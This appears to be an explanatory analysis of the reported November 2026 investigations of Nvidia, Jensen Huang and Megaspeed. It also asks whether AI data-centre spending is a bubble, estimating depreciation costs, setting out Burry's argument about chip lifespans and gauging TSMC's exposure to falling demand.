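In November 2026, several investigations of Nvidia and Jensen Huang raised the question of whether Nvidia's sales figures could be trusted, though most of the investigations concern security and exports.

On 8 November Nvidia's board said independent directors would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. According to EconoTimes, the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Huang resigned and later returned. *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) describes reports of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies considered her a Chinese intelligence asset.

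Officials suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia's restricted AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Democrats in Congress want to know whether Nvidia improperly influenced that investigation. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) adds that lawmakers and states are asking whether Nvidia got round the export rules. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, there were no public charges or court filings over Megaspeed, and most of the public information came from unnamed officials.

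The reported accounting investigation is the part that could bear on demand. Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP story, links it to questions about Nvidia's financial disclosures and its dealings with Megaspeed. Srivastava (2026), in *Jensen Huang Returns*, also lists corporate disclosures among the subjects regulators are examining. If Nvidia had reported sales that didn't happen, its revenue would be a poor measure of demand, but no one has publicly alleged this.

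If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, the chips had real buyers, but those buyers were in China, so the chips were never going to run in US data centres. Stricter enforcement of export rules could stop such sales and reduce demand a little. In October 2025 The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, or about 2 percent of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in the quarter to July 2026.

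The inquiry could also disrupt Nvidia's business. EconoTimes reports that a source in chip packaging and testing thought closer US scrutiny could affect Taiwan's suppliers over the next six months. Two other executives expected demand to hold because cloud providers were still investing and businesses needed more computing. An economist said any early effect on chip production would be small because many of Taiwanese exporters' orders for the first half of 2027 had already been placed.

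### Is it a bubble?

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and warned that it could end in a similar crash. But he told Reuters that a crash was less likely to harm the wider financial system, because companies were not paying for AI investment with debt and that investment had grown by less than 0.4 percent of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent in the dot-com years.

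A year later both reasons look weaker. The four largest buyers' capital spending has risen from about $250 billion in 2024 to a planned $730 billion or so in 2026, an increase equal to about 1.4 percent of US GDP. This measure differs slightly because it includes warehouses and data centres abroad, but it suggests that this boom has caught up with the previous one. The companies' free cash flow has also fallen by 70 percent in a year, which leaves them much less room to increase spending without borrowing.

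Whether the spending can pay for itself depends heavily on how long the chips last. In the third quarter, Alphabet put 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and network equipment and 35 percent into data centres. If the $730 billion for 2026 is divided the same way, and the servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, and the buildings 20, the assets lose about $92 billion of value a year. To cover that loss and give investors a 10 percent return, they have to bring in $165 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff.

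By comparison, annualized customer spending on cloud services was about $240 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That would be enough if running costs took less than about 30 percent of the extra revenue. But if the servers last only three years, the assets have to bring in about $244 billion a year, which is more than the extra revenue even before electricity costs.

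| | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss of value, servers | $79 billion | $158 billion |
| Yearly loss of value, buildings | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 10% return | $73 billion | $73 billion |
| Needed each year, after running costs | $165 billion | $244 billion |

The comparison is rough. Some of the $730 billion supports advertising and online shopping, and other companies earned part of the cloud revenue. New data centres also take time to fill, so 2026 spending should be judged mostly by revenue in 2027 and 2028.

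Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing crash, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. A new generation of accelerators arrives about every year, and power shortages encourage companies to replace older chips early. If he is right, AWS and Google Cloud are reporting profits that are too high now, and the chip costs they have yet to record will reduce their profits later.

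The best answer to Burry is that H100 rental prices rose after Nvidia had brought out much better chips, which wouldn't have happened if the H100 had become worthless. This could change quickly once chips are plentiful, because the least efficient ones would lose their customers first.

In the dot-com years, many of the telephone companies and start-ups that bought Cisco's equipment had few paying customers. By contrast, AWS and Google Cloud made $28.9 billion of operating income between them in the third quarter of 2026, and cloud providers were turning work away. A bubble in share prices is still possible, because investors can overpay for a company whose chips are all in use, just as they overpaid for Amazon in 1999.

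TSMC's exposure depends on how much demand would disappear if investors stopped funding AI companies. In July an analyst suggested that customers wanted 30 to 50 percent more of its newest chips than it could make. If a quarter of that demand depends on outside money and half of that portion disappears, demand would still be 14 to 31 percent higher than supply, and TSMC would hardly be affected. If half of the demand depends on outside money, because the cloud providers buy so much on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic, losing half of that portion would leave demand between 2.5 percent below supply and 12.5 percent above it. By 2028, when TSMC's new fabs begin to add a lot of supply, there would be much less excess demand to absorb the loss.
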